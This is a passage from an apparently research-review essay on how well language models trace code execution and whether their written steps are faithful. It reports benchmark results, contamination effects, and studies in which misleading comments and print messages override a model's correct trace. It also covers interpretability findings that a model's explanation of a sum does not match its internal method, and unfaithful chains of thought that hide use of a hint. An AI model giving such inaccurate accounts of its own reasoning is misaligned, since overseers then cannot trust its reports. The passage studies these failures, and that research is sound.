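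Steps that use longer lists are also harder to trace. In a separate test with traces of about five steps, GPT-4o had to read items from lists. It got an average of 5.2 steps right before its first error when the lists had 5 to 10 items, but only 3.2 when they had 50 to 55. A program that keeps adding to a list therefore becomes harder to trace as it runs. Copying a list from one step to the next was a common source of errors even for the strongest models, which repeated some items and dropped others.

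Mistakes also affect the steps that follow. A model that writes 10 instead of 7 while tracing the small program can apply the rules correctly from then on and still get every later value wrong. Counting every wrong line in a trace can therefore make one mistake look like a dozen.

On the other hand, a reasoning model can notice a mistake and correct it before giving its final trace. Sun and colleagues tested this indirectly by making the reasoning model QwQ-32B write the trace immediately, without its usual long chain of thought. Its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 23.3%. The model wrote every step of the program in both cases, so the difference came from the extra text beforehand, in which it could work things out and check them. Part of the drop may come from making the model work in a way it wasn't trained for, as with the reasoning models that He and colleagues tested. Some mistakes also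 don't change the final output, so accuracy on outputs can stay higher than accuracy on whole traces.

### Real projects and newer models

Most of these programs are much simpler than the code people use at work. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) takes some problems from earlier benchmarks and some from widely used Python projects, where one function may call several others and pass around objects with many fields. The researchers measured nine features of each problem, including the number of branches, the depth of nesting and the use of outside libraries. They counted a problem as complex if it was in the top quarter on at least six of these features. No problem from the earlier benchmarks met this standard.

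Five models from late 2025, each tested with more and with less reasoning, correctly predicted an average of 72.3% of outputs for the simpler problems and 36.1% for the complex ones. The best, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 78.4% and 44.4%.

Many of the individual mistakes resemble those Abdollahi and colleagues described. Gemini-3-Pro treated `nan`, a special value meaning "not a number", as an ordinary finite number, so it missed the branch the program took. Claude-Haiku-4.5 started a loop counter at 1 when the code started it at 2, and so predicted an error that never happened. An early version of CWM, a model that Meta trained partly on recordings of program runs, followed the code correctly but turned the text "0" into the number 0. That counted as wrong because Python treats the two as different.

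Part of the difficulty was writing out the answer. The output of a complex problem can be an object with many fields that all have to be right, so Liu and colleagues gave the models a template to fill in. Without the template, the five models' average score on complex problems with full reasoning fell from 39.0% to 23.6%. Step-by-step instructions and worked chains in the prompt had a less consistent effect. Removing them lowered three models' scores by only about one percentage point across all problems, but DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 15 points and CWM lost 10.

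*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), published in October, has results for more recent models. The benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult contest problems. Each case includes four questions. Two concern the final output of the same code, on one input that leads to a shorter run and one that leads to a longer run. The other two concern the values of certain variables on the longer run, once partway through a loop and once just after it ends. In one case, the short input takes a loop through 5 iterations and the long one takes it through 1,002. The models couldn't run code or use other tools. With reasoning turned on, they scored as follows:

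| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27b | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

Reasoning made a large difference. With it off or at its minimum, GPT-5.6-sol got 46.2% of the outputs right on shorter runs, and less than 13% of the states. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released the month before, so the best current models may do better.

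Comparing shorter and longer runs is useful because the code is identical in both. In 2,397 pairs of runs of Python programs, a model was right on the shorter run and wrong on the longer one 528 times, and the reverse happened 147 times. This doesn't prove that the extra steps caused the errors, because a different input can also send the program down other branches and produce larger numbers or a longer answer. In the case with 1,002 iterations, the output was 251502, compared with 9 for the short input. The questions about state are also harder because the model has to get several values right and give them in a set format.

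The models failed almost completely on a few programs. The benchmark included 30 inputs for one function from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks of connected points. Across the four kinds of question, the most successful setting produced 6 correct answers out of 120. The other six settings, including those with reasoning turned off, produced none.

It is hard to tell from a program's source code whether a model will trace it correctly. Liu and colleagues found that models did worse as complexity increased on each of nine measures. But in the study by Abdollahi and colleagues, the programs that models failed on had fewer branches on average than those they got right, and the 2026 benchmark showed no consistent link between branching and errors. The studies probably disagree because they compared different ranges of code. Liu and colleagues compared code ranging from toy functions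 to large software projects, which differ in many ways at once. Among similar programs, the input can matter more than the code, and a measure based only on the source is the same whether the program runs for 5 iterations or 1,002.

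## Does a right output show that the steps followed the code?

A model can get an output right after tracing the program wrongly. The small program from the first section adds each number that is greater than `total`, subtracts 1 otherwise, and returns the remainder after division by 5. Suppose a model misreads it as a program that adds up all the numbers. On [3, 5, 4, 9] it would write:

| x | total in the real run | total in the false trace |
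|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 9 | 16 | 21 |

The last two states are false, but 16 and 21 both leave a remainder of 1, so the output is correct. This model would get full marks on a test that checks only outputs, and training that rewards only correct outputs would reward its trace.

A different input can expose the mistake, but the tester has to choose it well. On [3, 5, 4, 6], the real run goes 3, 8, 7, 6 and returns 1, while the plain sum goes 3, 8, 12, 18 and gives 3. If the last number is 8 or more, the real run adds it to 7 and the plain sum adds it to 12. The two totals then differ by 5, which leaves the remainder the same. Someone who tried 9, 10 and 50 as the last number would see three right outputs and might conclude that the model had understood the program.

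The model can also be right by luck. This program has only five possible outputs, so random guessing would be right a fifth of the time. For a function that returns `True` or `False`, it would be right half the time. A correct list of twenty numbers is much better evidence that the model followed the code.

### New inputs for old programs

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether models that give the right output for one input to a function also do so for other inputs. They took 684 functions from CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and made ten altered inputs for each.

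| Model | Right on the original input | Right on altered inputs | Programs with every output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about equally well on the original inputs but are 20 points apart on the altered ones. GPT-5.2 may have memorised some of the benchmark, which had been public for almost two years when OpenAI released the model. Its score also fell to about 76% when Spiess and colleagues kept the original inputs but renamed the variables or rearranged the code. But they ran the models at their default settings, which may have allowed some models more reasoning than others.

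The last column shows that errors cluster here too. If GPT-5.2's errors had been spread evenly, it would have got all ten altered inputs right on only about 10% of the programs. It did so on 56%, so it must have been reliable on some programs and unreliable on others. A single right output doesn't show which kind a program is.

The models did even worse on inputs that make a program crash. GPT-5 Nano named the right error 72% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5.2 15%. The prompt asked for an output value, which may have led them to make up a plausible one.

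### Right outputs with wrong explanations

Testing a model on altered inputs still checks only its outputs. To find out how often a right output comes with false steps, someone has to read the steps that came with right outputs, which Abdollahi and colleagues didn't do.

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) checked whether right outputs came with sound explanations. They gave nine models 479 problems from LiveCodeBench and asked each model to predict the output and explain its reasoning. Most models could try again after learning that an answer was wrong, for up to five rounds. Experienced programmers then labelled every explanation that came with a right output, without knowing which model had written it. Each explanation received three labels, and the programmers resolved any disagreements. To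 count as sound, an explanation had to describe correctly how the program got from the input to the output.

| Model | Right outputs | Share of right outputs with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| GraniteCode (8B) | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| SemCoder (7B) | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 62.6% | 10.3% |
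| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

For the weakest models, about half of the right outputs came with a bad explanation. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the experts found about one such case each. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences. Qwen3-Coder got fewer outputs right than Qwen2.5-Coder, but its right outputs came with flawed reasoning less often. SemCoder did better than Mistral, CodeGemma and GraniteCode, possibly because its developers trained it to describe what a program does as it runs. It did not do better than Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the same size.

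One of the problems was a function that checks whether a string is an acronym of a list of words. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", it joins the first letters into "aa", compares that with "a" and returns `False`. Mistral and CodeGemma both answered `False`. Mistral's explanation was that "apple" doesn't begin with "a". CodeGemma's was that the words begin with "a" but the string begins with "a", which is not a difference.

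The experts may have been too lenient, since two of the explanations that the paper presents as sound contain false statements. GraniteCode first answered `True` to the acronym problem. After feedback that this was wrong, it switched to `False` and gave as its reason that the first letters of the two words are "an". Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8. On its second try it listed 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and gave the total as 7. The total is right, but the list leaves out 3 and so has only six numbers. If the experts accepted many explanations like these, the real shares of flawed reasoning are higher than those in the table.

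The low shares for the newest models could also be misleading. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out that Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 came out after LiveCodeBench and may have been trained on its problems.

### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also rewrote the programs in five ways that leave the output the same. They renamed variables, turned comparisons around, swapped the two branches of an `if`, converted `for` loops to `while` loops, and moved the last one or two iterations of a loop to after the loop. In the small program, turning the comparison around would change `if x > total` to `if total < x`. A model that follows the code should give the same answer to both versions.

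The last of these rewrites, partial loop unrolling, produced the largest reported drops. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 from 100% to 29.6%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models depend heavily on how a program is written.

These drops probably greatly overstate the harm from unrolling. Seven of the nine models kept between 29% and 33% of their original score after unrolling, although their original scores ranged from 33% to 100%. It would be odd for unrolling to harm such different models in the same proportion. The pattern makes more sense if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled this way and the rest counted as failures. Renaming, which works on nearly any program, raised the scores of eight of the nine models.

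Two other studies found smaller effects from similar rewrites. Spiess and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.2% on the original CRUXEval programs, 95.8% after changes to the structure and 98.4% after renaming. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced simple conditions with complicated equivalents, and 17 models lost an average of only 1.6 percentage points when answering directly. Models are somewhat sensitive to how a program is written, but a 70-point drop isn't good evidence that they can't follow the program.

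### Changing what a program does

A different test is to change a program so that its output changes too. A model that relies on memory of the original program may still give the original output.

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) call this error reversion in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*. If `total - 1` in the small program is changed to `total + 1`, the total on [3, 5, 4, 9] goes 3, 8, 9, 10, and the output is 0. A model that answers 1, the original program's output, has reverted, while one that answers 4 has made some other mistake.

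Yang and colleagues changed one operator, number or keyword in each program. They kept only changes that altered the output without causing an error, and when several qualified, they chose one that ran nearly the same lines as before. The programs all processed lists and came in two sets. GPT-4o wrote the 112 programs in the first set, which were common functions such as sorting and searching. The researchers randomly generated the 100 programs in the second set from a small number of operations, so models were unlikely to have seen anything like them. Each program had three inputs. The older models wrote out their steps after seeing worked examples, and the reasoning models wrote their usual long chains.

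| Model | Common functions, original: right | Common functions, changed: right | Common functions, changed: reversion | Random programs, changed: reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 85.4% | 31.6% | 55.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3% | 68.1% | 28.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
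| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The reversion figures leave out programs that return `True` or `False`, where any wrong answer would count as a reversion.)

GPT-4o's perfect score on the original functions was therefore misleading. When one symbol was changed, it got a fifth of the outputs wrong, and most of its wrong answers were the original function's output. The three reasoning models at the bottom of the table almost never made this mistake.

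DeepSeek-Coder-7B got only 24% of the random programs right after the change, but it rarely gave the original program's output. This suggests that familiarity caused most of the reversions, not just the difficulty of noticing a changed symbol. A model can revert without having seen the exact program before. GPT-4o did so on 8.6% of changed solutions to LeetCode contests held after its training data ended, probably because new programs contain common patterns.

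A reversion shows that the model didn't follow the program it was given, but not exactly what it did instead. It might have recognised a sorting function and given a sorted list without tracing anything, or it might have traced every line but read the changed symbol as the usual one.

In another test, the researchers showed models both versions, without saying that one was an altered copy, and asked them to predict the output of whichever they were more confident about. With the common functions, o3-mini chose the original 97% of the time, even though it could trace both versions almost perfectly. With the random programs, it chose each about half the time. So a model can favour familiar code even when it can trace unfamiliar code well.

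### Misleading comments, names and messages

Real code contains a lot of text meant for human readers. Python ignores comments, and a variable works the same way whatever its name. *CodeCrash* uses 1,279 questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench to test whether models also ignore comments and variable names.

When Lam and colleagues replaced names with generic ones such as `Var_1`, accuracy on direct answers fell by 8.2 percentage points on LiveCodeBench but only 2.4 on CRUXEval. The functions in CRUXEval are already called `f`, while those in LiveCodeBench have names that describe what they do. The models had therefore been getting some right outputs with help from the names.

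The researchers then added false text in three forms. Some programs got comments that contradicted the code, for example that a variable "is ignored during runtime". Others got similar messages in `print` statements, which display text when the program runs but don't change what the function returns. The third form was a comment with a plausible but wrong answer, such as "The return value is 3". A separate test combined generic names, complicated conditions and useless extra code. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the 17 models lost on average.

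| Change to the program | Answering directly | Writing steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Structural changes combined | 25% | 15% |
| Misleading comments | 24% | 15% |
| Misleading `print` messages | 24% | 20% |
| Comment with a wrong answer | 20% | 6% |

Writing out steps helped most against the wrong answers and least with `print` messages. Python does run those lines, so a model tracing the program will often copy the messages into its steps and may then treat them as facts about the code.

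Qwen2.5-72B traced a program that counts how often each character occurs in a string. It counted every character correctly, but one of the program's `print` messages falsely described the function as returning an empty list. The model wrote that, since "the return statement is independent of any variables, it returns an empty list", and gave an empty list as its answer. In another case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traced a loop in code with a comment that gave 3 as the return value. It traced the loop correctly and ended with `ans = 4`, but two lines later it wrote "Final value of ans is 3" and answered 3. Without the comment, it made the same calculations and answered 4.

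In both cases nearly all the steps were valid, but the last step contradicted them, so a reader who checked only the loop would have found no error.

Extra code can mislead a model too. DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified several pieces of useless code in one program, including a loop that never ran. But then it treated the next useful line as part of that loop, skipped it, and got the wrong output.

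Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, one of them at two levels of effort. The results below are for LiveCodeBench programs with a wrong answer in a comment.

| Model | Accuracy without the comment | Accuracy with it | Average length of reasoning in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1,084 → 3,767 |
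| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 → 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B nearly always kept to the right answer, though they wrote more than twice as much before giving it. More effort made the problem worse for o3-mini. Misleading `print` messages had much less effect on these models, lowering their scores by less than 4 points on either benchmark.

QwQ-32B had a different problem on four of the 479 programs, where it wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In one of them, it correctly computed the answer as -1 and got -1 again when it checked. Then it referred to a comment giving the answer as 12. It repeated the trace and still got -1, began searching for sums that would make 12, and finally wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

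A later study from the same group, *TREAT* by Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), tested 26 models with several of these changes, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Performance fell by an average of 14.1%. That average includes models as old as GPT-3.5, so the best models may have lost much less.

### Large steps in place of small ones

Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, usually translate it first into an intermediate form with very small steps. A line like `total = total + x` becomes separate instructions to load two values, add them and store the result. Most of the helpful variable names disappear.

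In *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models on C++ solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems and on the compiler's intermediate representation of each solution. The models had to simulate each program and judge whether its test assertions held. GPT-4 judged all the assertions correctly for 118 programs in C++ but only 59 in intermediate representation. Code Llama, a model trained on source code, fell from 131 to 44.

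The models' written logs typically had five to seven large steps, such as working out what the function was for, looking at the input, performing the operations and comparing the result, instead of going through the instructions one by one. One program removed strings of odd length from a list and sorted the rest. The model recognised the sorting but skipped the removal. In 35 of the 164 cases, GPT-4 guessed from the function's name or from a pattern in the expected results.

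The assertions came from HumanEval's own tests, which check that a function does what it is supposed to do, so a model can often be right by guessing that the function works, without tracing it. For example, one function checked whether a list could be sorted by repeatedly moving its last item to the front. The models predicted that it passed from its purpose, without going through the moves.

These models are now old. The compiler's code was also longer than the C++, so the lower scores weren't necessarily due to skipping. The logs are even weaker evidence of what happened inside the networks, because a model may compute something it doesn't write down.

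### Familiar code, helpful text and skipped steps

A model can produce the right output without an accurate trace if it has seen similar code, relies on text such as function names, or skips steps. These often happen together. For example, a function called `sort_list` has a helpful name and probably resembles code from the training data, and the model may skip straight to a sorted list.

The evidence for reliance on text is the most direct. In the tests with comments, Lam and colleagues changed only text that Python ignores, so the correct answers stayed the same. The evidence for familiarity is also good, because the same kinds of change caused many reversions on common functions and few on random ones. Skipped steps are harder to establish, and Jiang and colleagues found them by reading logs rather than by changing one thing and measuring the effect.

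None of the three is needed to explain the false trace at the start of this section. A model could misread the small program, write down every step of the wrong calculation, and still get 1 because 16 and 21 have the same remainder.

One reply to *CodeCrash* is that relying on comments is sensible. Programmers usually write them to explain what their code does, and most are roughly accurate. A model asked to summarise a function or fix a bug should read them, since a comment that contradicts the code may be the first sign of a mistake. Even when predicting outputs, a model that gets only half its direct answers right might do better to trust a comment than its own guess.

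This is a fair defence of some direct answers, but it doesn't work for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Qwen2.5-72B in the examples above. The task was to give the code's exact output, and both models had already worked it out correctly before they switched to the false text. DeepSeek-R1 usually responded more sensibly. It spent longer on programs with a false comment but nearly always gave the code's actual output.

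Lam and colleagues also told three models to ignore comments. If the models were using the comments as evidence they could disregard, this instruction should have restored their accuracy. On LiveCodeBench with misleading comments, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 70% to 82% when the model wrote steps, still well below its 92% without the comments. When the model answered directly, accuracy rose only from 40% to 42%.

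### Valid steps and faithful steps

Comparing a trace with a real run can show whether every step is valid. Testing a model with changed inputs, rewritten programs and false comments can show that it doesn't reliably follow the code, even when nobody reads its steps. Neither method examines the computation inside the network, so neither can establish whether the steps are faithful to it. The false trace 3, 8, 12, 21 would faithfully report a mistake if the network actually added up all the numbers.

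False comments provide some evidence about faithfulness because they reveal one cause of the answer. In another case from *CodeCrash*, GPT-4o built the correct dictionary step by step, then answered as though the line that updated it had no effect, which matched a false comment in the code. Its trace didn't mention any comments, so someone who read only the trace would see that the answer was inconsistent with the steps but wouldn't learn where it came from.

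Changing the inputs can help in a similar way. Suppose a model is given the list [3, 5, 4, 6], writes the running totals 3, 8, 12, 18, and then answers 1. That is the right output, but the model can't have reached it by correctly taking the remainder when the written 18 is divided by 5, which is 3. If the model answers 3, the answer agrees with the trace, but the network might still have added all four numbers at once and written the running totals separately.

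## What does the network compute while it handles a program or a sum?

The clearest mismatch so far between a model's account of a calculation and the calculation itself concerns a two-digit sum.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together these determine the answer, since a sum that is between 88 and 97, for example, and ends in 5 must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

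The model probably learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. Its training text contained many explanations of carrying that it could imitate, but predicting sums correctly required only some method that works, and nothing made the explanation match that method.

The explanation came after the answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have used the 15 and the 1. The case shows that a model can give a fluent and valid account of a method it didn't use, but it doesn't show that steps written on the way to an answer are unfaithful. Even a written calculation doesn't describe how the network produces the 15.

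To find the two paths, Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of the network, replacing some of the original parts with 30 million simpler units called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features influenced which, then tested their findings on the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they traced a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

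This method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The addition case is good evidence that such a mismatch can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does.

### Probes and patching

Most studies of activations use one of two simpler tools. One is the probe, a small classifier that uses the activations at one layer to predict something about a program, such as the value of `total` after the third number. A researcher runs the model on many programs, saves the activations, and trains the probe on them. If the probe does well on new programs, the activations contain that information. Most probes are linear. They score each possible value with a weighted sum of the activations, so they can't do much computation of their own.

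Probes can do some computation themselves. Suppose a program sums a list, and the network's activations hold the first two numbers, 3 and 5, separately. A probe trained to predict `total` after the second number can learn to add them, even if the network never does. Activations also hold a lot of information that has no effect on the network's answer, so a probe may find a value the network doesn't use. Both problems also apply to probes that predict a model's final answer partway through a chain of thought.

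Patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one place, then repeats one of the runs but overwrites some activations with those from the other. Take the small program from earlier, which returns 1 for [3, 5, 4, 9] and 2 for [3, 5, 4, 10]. Before it picks a token, the network gives every candidate a score. Suppose that 2 scores 3 points below 1 on the first list and 5 points above it on the second. The researcher reruns the first list with activations from the second at one layer and one token, and now 2 scores 1 point above. The usual measure is the share of the difference that the patch recovers:

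recovery = (patched − original) / (other − original) = (1 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 0.5

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it shifted the scores all the way to those of the other run. A high value shows that the patched activations carried information that helps explain why the two inputs get different scores. It doesn't show how the network computed that information, and other activations may have high values for a different pair of inputs.

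*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding information in a model doesn't guarantee being able to use it to control the model's behaviour. The researchers studied the roles that variables play in code, such as accumulating a result, as `total` does. Given a piece of code and a copy edited to remove the role, their probes scored the original higher 81% to 88% of the time. The researchers then removed features associated with these roles from three models while the models wrote code. In the largest model, the role disappeared from the code in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Removing random features worked about as well at eliminating the role while leaving a program that passed. Removing a feature everywhere is a crude intervention, so the models may still use the information in some other form, but the probes'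 success doesn't show that they do.

### Following assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used both tools on a small Transformer that they trained from scratch. Each of its programs had 16 assignments and a last line asking for the value of one variable. A shortened example looks like this:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
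#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z gets its value from q, q from b, and b is 8. The lines with k and m are distractions. After training, the network answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

To find the network's method, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the relevant chain and patched activations from the altered program into the original run. In this example, the new number would reach the right-hand side of `q = b`, then that of `z = q` in a later layer, and finally the question. They also trained probes to read the values of all 26 possible variables at the end of each line. The best probe recovered the full program state 8.9% of the time and the value of an assigned variable 30.9% of the time. Most of the 8.9% may come from the first line or two, where there is hardly any state to recover.

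Wu and colleagues conclude that the network tracks only the relevant assignments and does not keep a complete program state. The claim that it keeps no complete state is better supported than the claim that it tracks only relevant assignments. In this kind of Transformer, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, and the question comes last, so the network cannot determine that `m = k` is irrelevant while processing that line. It may well compute a value for every line and store it at that line, where a probe that looks for all the variables in one place would miss it. In either case, a written trace that listed every variable after every line would be valid but would not describe how this network stores values.

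Early in training, the network also learned a shortcut, which was to give the number on the first line. This was often right because long chains tended to start there, and together with a similar rule for the second line it brought accuracy to 56%. The network later learned the general method but kept the first-line shortcut. When the answer was on line 1, the first layer often moved the number straight to the end of the question. The shortcut worked badly on programs much shorter or longer than those in training, where accuracy fell sharply if the answer was on line 1 but stayed high if it was further down. Nobody could tell from a correct output on a normal program which method had produced it.

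### Keeping track of rearrangements

A network can process a list of swaps in few layers by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results, and so on. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested whether trained networks do this. They trained language models to read lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the arrangement after each one.

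Some models learned the pairing method, and others learned a version that starts with parity, which is whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. An odd number of swaps can never produce the same arrangement as an even number, so parity rules out half of the possible arrangements. In the earlier example, six swaps turned A B C D E into E B D C A. No list of six swaps could have produced B E D C A, which is one swap away from that result. A network can compute parity for the whole list in a few layers because parity doesn't depend on the order of the swaps. After computing parity, these models used pairing to choose among the remaining arrangements.

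To tell the methods apart, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement in a list and patched the original activations back in at one layer, for the first few positions only. If this restored the original answer, information about the first rearrangement was still within those positions. The distance this information had moved grew exponentially with depth, as it should if each layer doubles the length of the combined stretches. In a network that worked through the list one item at a time, it would move one position per layer. Probes supported this result. Their accuracy at reading the arrangement also rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and they could read parity from early layers only in the models that used it.

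The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any model. They caution that a method's expected pattern doesn't prove that a network uses exactly that method. Still, the finding is striking because of what these models put out. Read in order, their answers form the table that a person would get by applying one rearrangement after another. Every row can be valid even though the network didn't calculate it from the row above. (It couldn't read its earlier answers, as a model writing a chain of thought can.)

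Models that used only pairing generally did better on longer lists, while those that used parity still got the parity right on lists too long for them to get the arrangement right. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned.

### Readable, usable and correct

A probe may be able to read an answer from a network's activations before the network can give that answer. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with short Python programs whose output is a single digit, which the models had to give immediately. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe to read the correct digit from the activations. They also patched the activations into a run on a prompt that contained the question but not the code, to test whether the model's remaining layers could produce the digit from them.

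In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer became readable an average of 10.7 layers before it became usable. Across 16 models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the network's depth. A probe that chooses among ten digits will sometimes be right by luck, which could make an answer seem readable too early. The main results held when Chen and colleagues required success in two or three layers in a row. This is only a partial check, because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

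Models also went wrong at different stages. In some programs, the correct answer became usable but the model then gave a wrong one. The share of programs where this happened rose from 25% with two arithmetic steps to 48% with four. With nested function calls, the correct answer more often never became usable. The share of programs where it never did and no wrong digit stood out either rose from 19% with one level of calls to 57% with three.

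Reinserting the earlier activations at a later point corrected an average of 48% of the answers that had become usable and then been lost, so it is unlikely that all of them were lucky readings. Someone who saw only the wrong digit could not tell a lost answer from one the network never completed.

Chen and colleagues also compared programs containing loops with versions of the same programs that wrote out every iteration. The answer became readable at about the same layer in both, but it became usable more often with the loop. This is better evidence that unrolling a loop can affect a model than the 70-point drops Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported, because Chen and colleagues had both versions of every program.

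Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested six models on tracking a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as a random choice among the candidates would.

The probe never did better than the models' own output scores, in which the right value was often still the second choice. Its results therefore don't show that the models had worked out the right value and then lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, and always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model always answers A, so it is wrong whenever the answer is B. But the right answer can be read from B's score, so a probe could be correct on every one of the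 model's mistakes even though no information was missing from the output scores.

Their other tests on computed values were less successful. On real Python programs, the probe did about as well at finding a variable's final value as a random choice among the values in the prompt. In a task about objects moving between boxes, it identified the original contents much better than the current ones. On CRUXEval, the models made only 7 to 12 mistakes each, far fewer than the 40 the researchers had planned to require. So the evidence that models represent the right value internally when they output a wrong one comes only from fairly simple programs.

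### How a misleading word reaches the answer

The *CodeCrash* experiments showed that false comments can change a model's output, but not how. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used patching to follow the effect through the network. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the first, the names and comments matched the code. In the second, they changed a word, for example from "even" to "odd", so that it contradicted the code. In the third, they left the words alone and changed the code, for example from 0 to 1.

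When four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the outputs directly, their accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on average if the words and the code disagreed, and many of the wrong answers were the ones the words suggested. The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary code, because the researchers included only functions that produced such a conflict in at least one of the four models.

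They then patched activations between the matching and conflicting versions, one layer and one token at a time. The effect typically peaked in three places:

| Where | Typical layer | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The results in the top and bottom rows are almost inevitable, because replacing a word's activations in an early layer is nearly the same as replacing the word, and by the late layers the last token's activations largely determine the answer. The middle row is more informative. In the median run, only one token in that row had a substantial effect. In a function that tested whether a number was even, that token was the `0` in the code. A word that Python ignores had affected the activations at a token that Python uses. So when the network gives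 a wrong answer, the misleading word may have changed how it represented the code, rather than making it skip the code.

### Comparing activations with a written chain

The models in these experiments on programs mostly answered without a chain of thought, so there was usually no chain to compare with the activations. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on exam-style questions. It uses the Jacobian lens, which translates activations at any layer into the words they make the model more likely to write. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B a question and a finished chain, applied the lens at the ends of sentences and clauses, and trained a classifier to separate faithful chains from unfaithful ones.

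The labels came from two benchmarks. In BonaFide, every question contained a misleading hint, and only chains whose final answer followed the hint were included. A chain counted as faithful if it acknowledged using the hint, and 87.5% of the 1,016 chains did not. In FaithCoT-Bench, expert annotators judged which chains were faithful.

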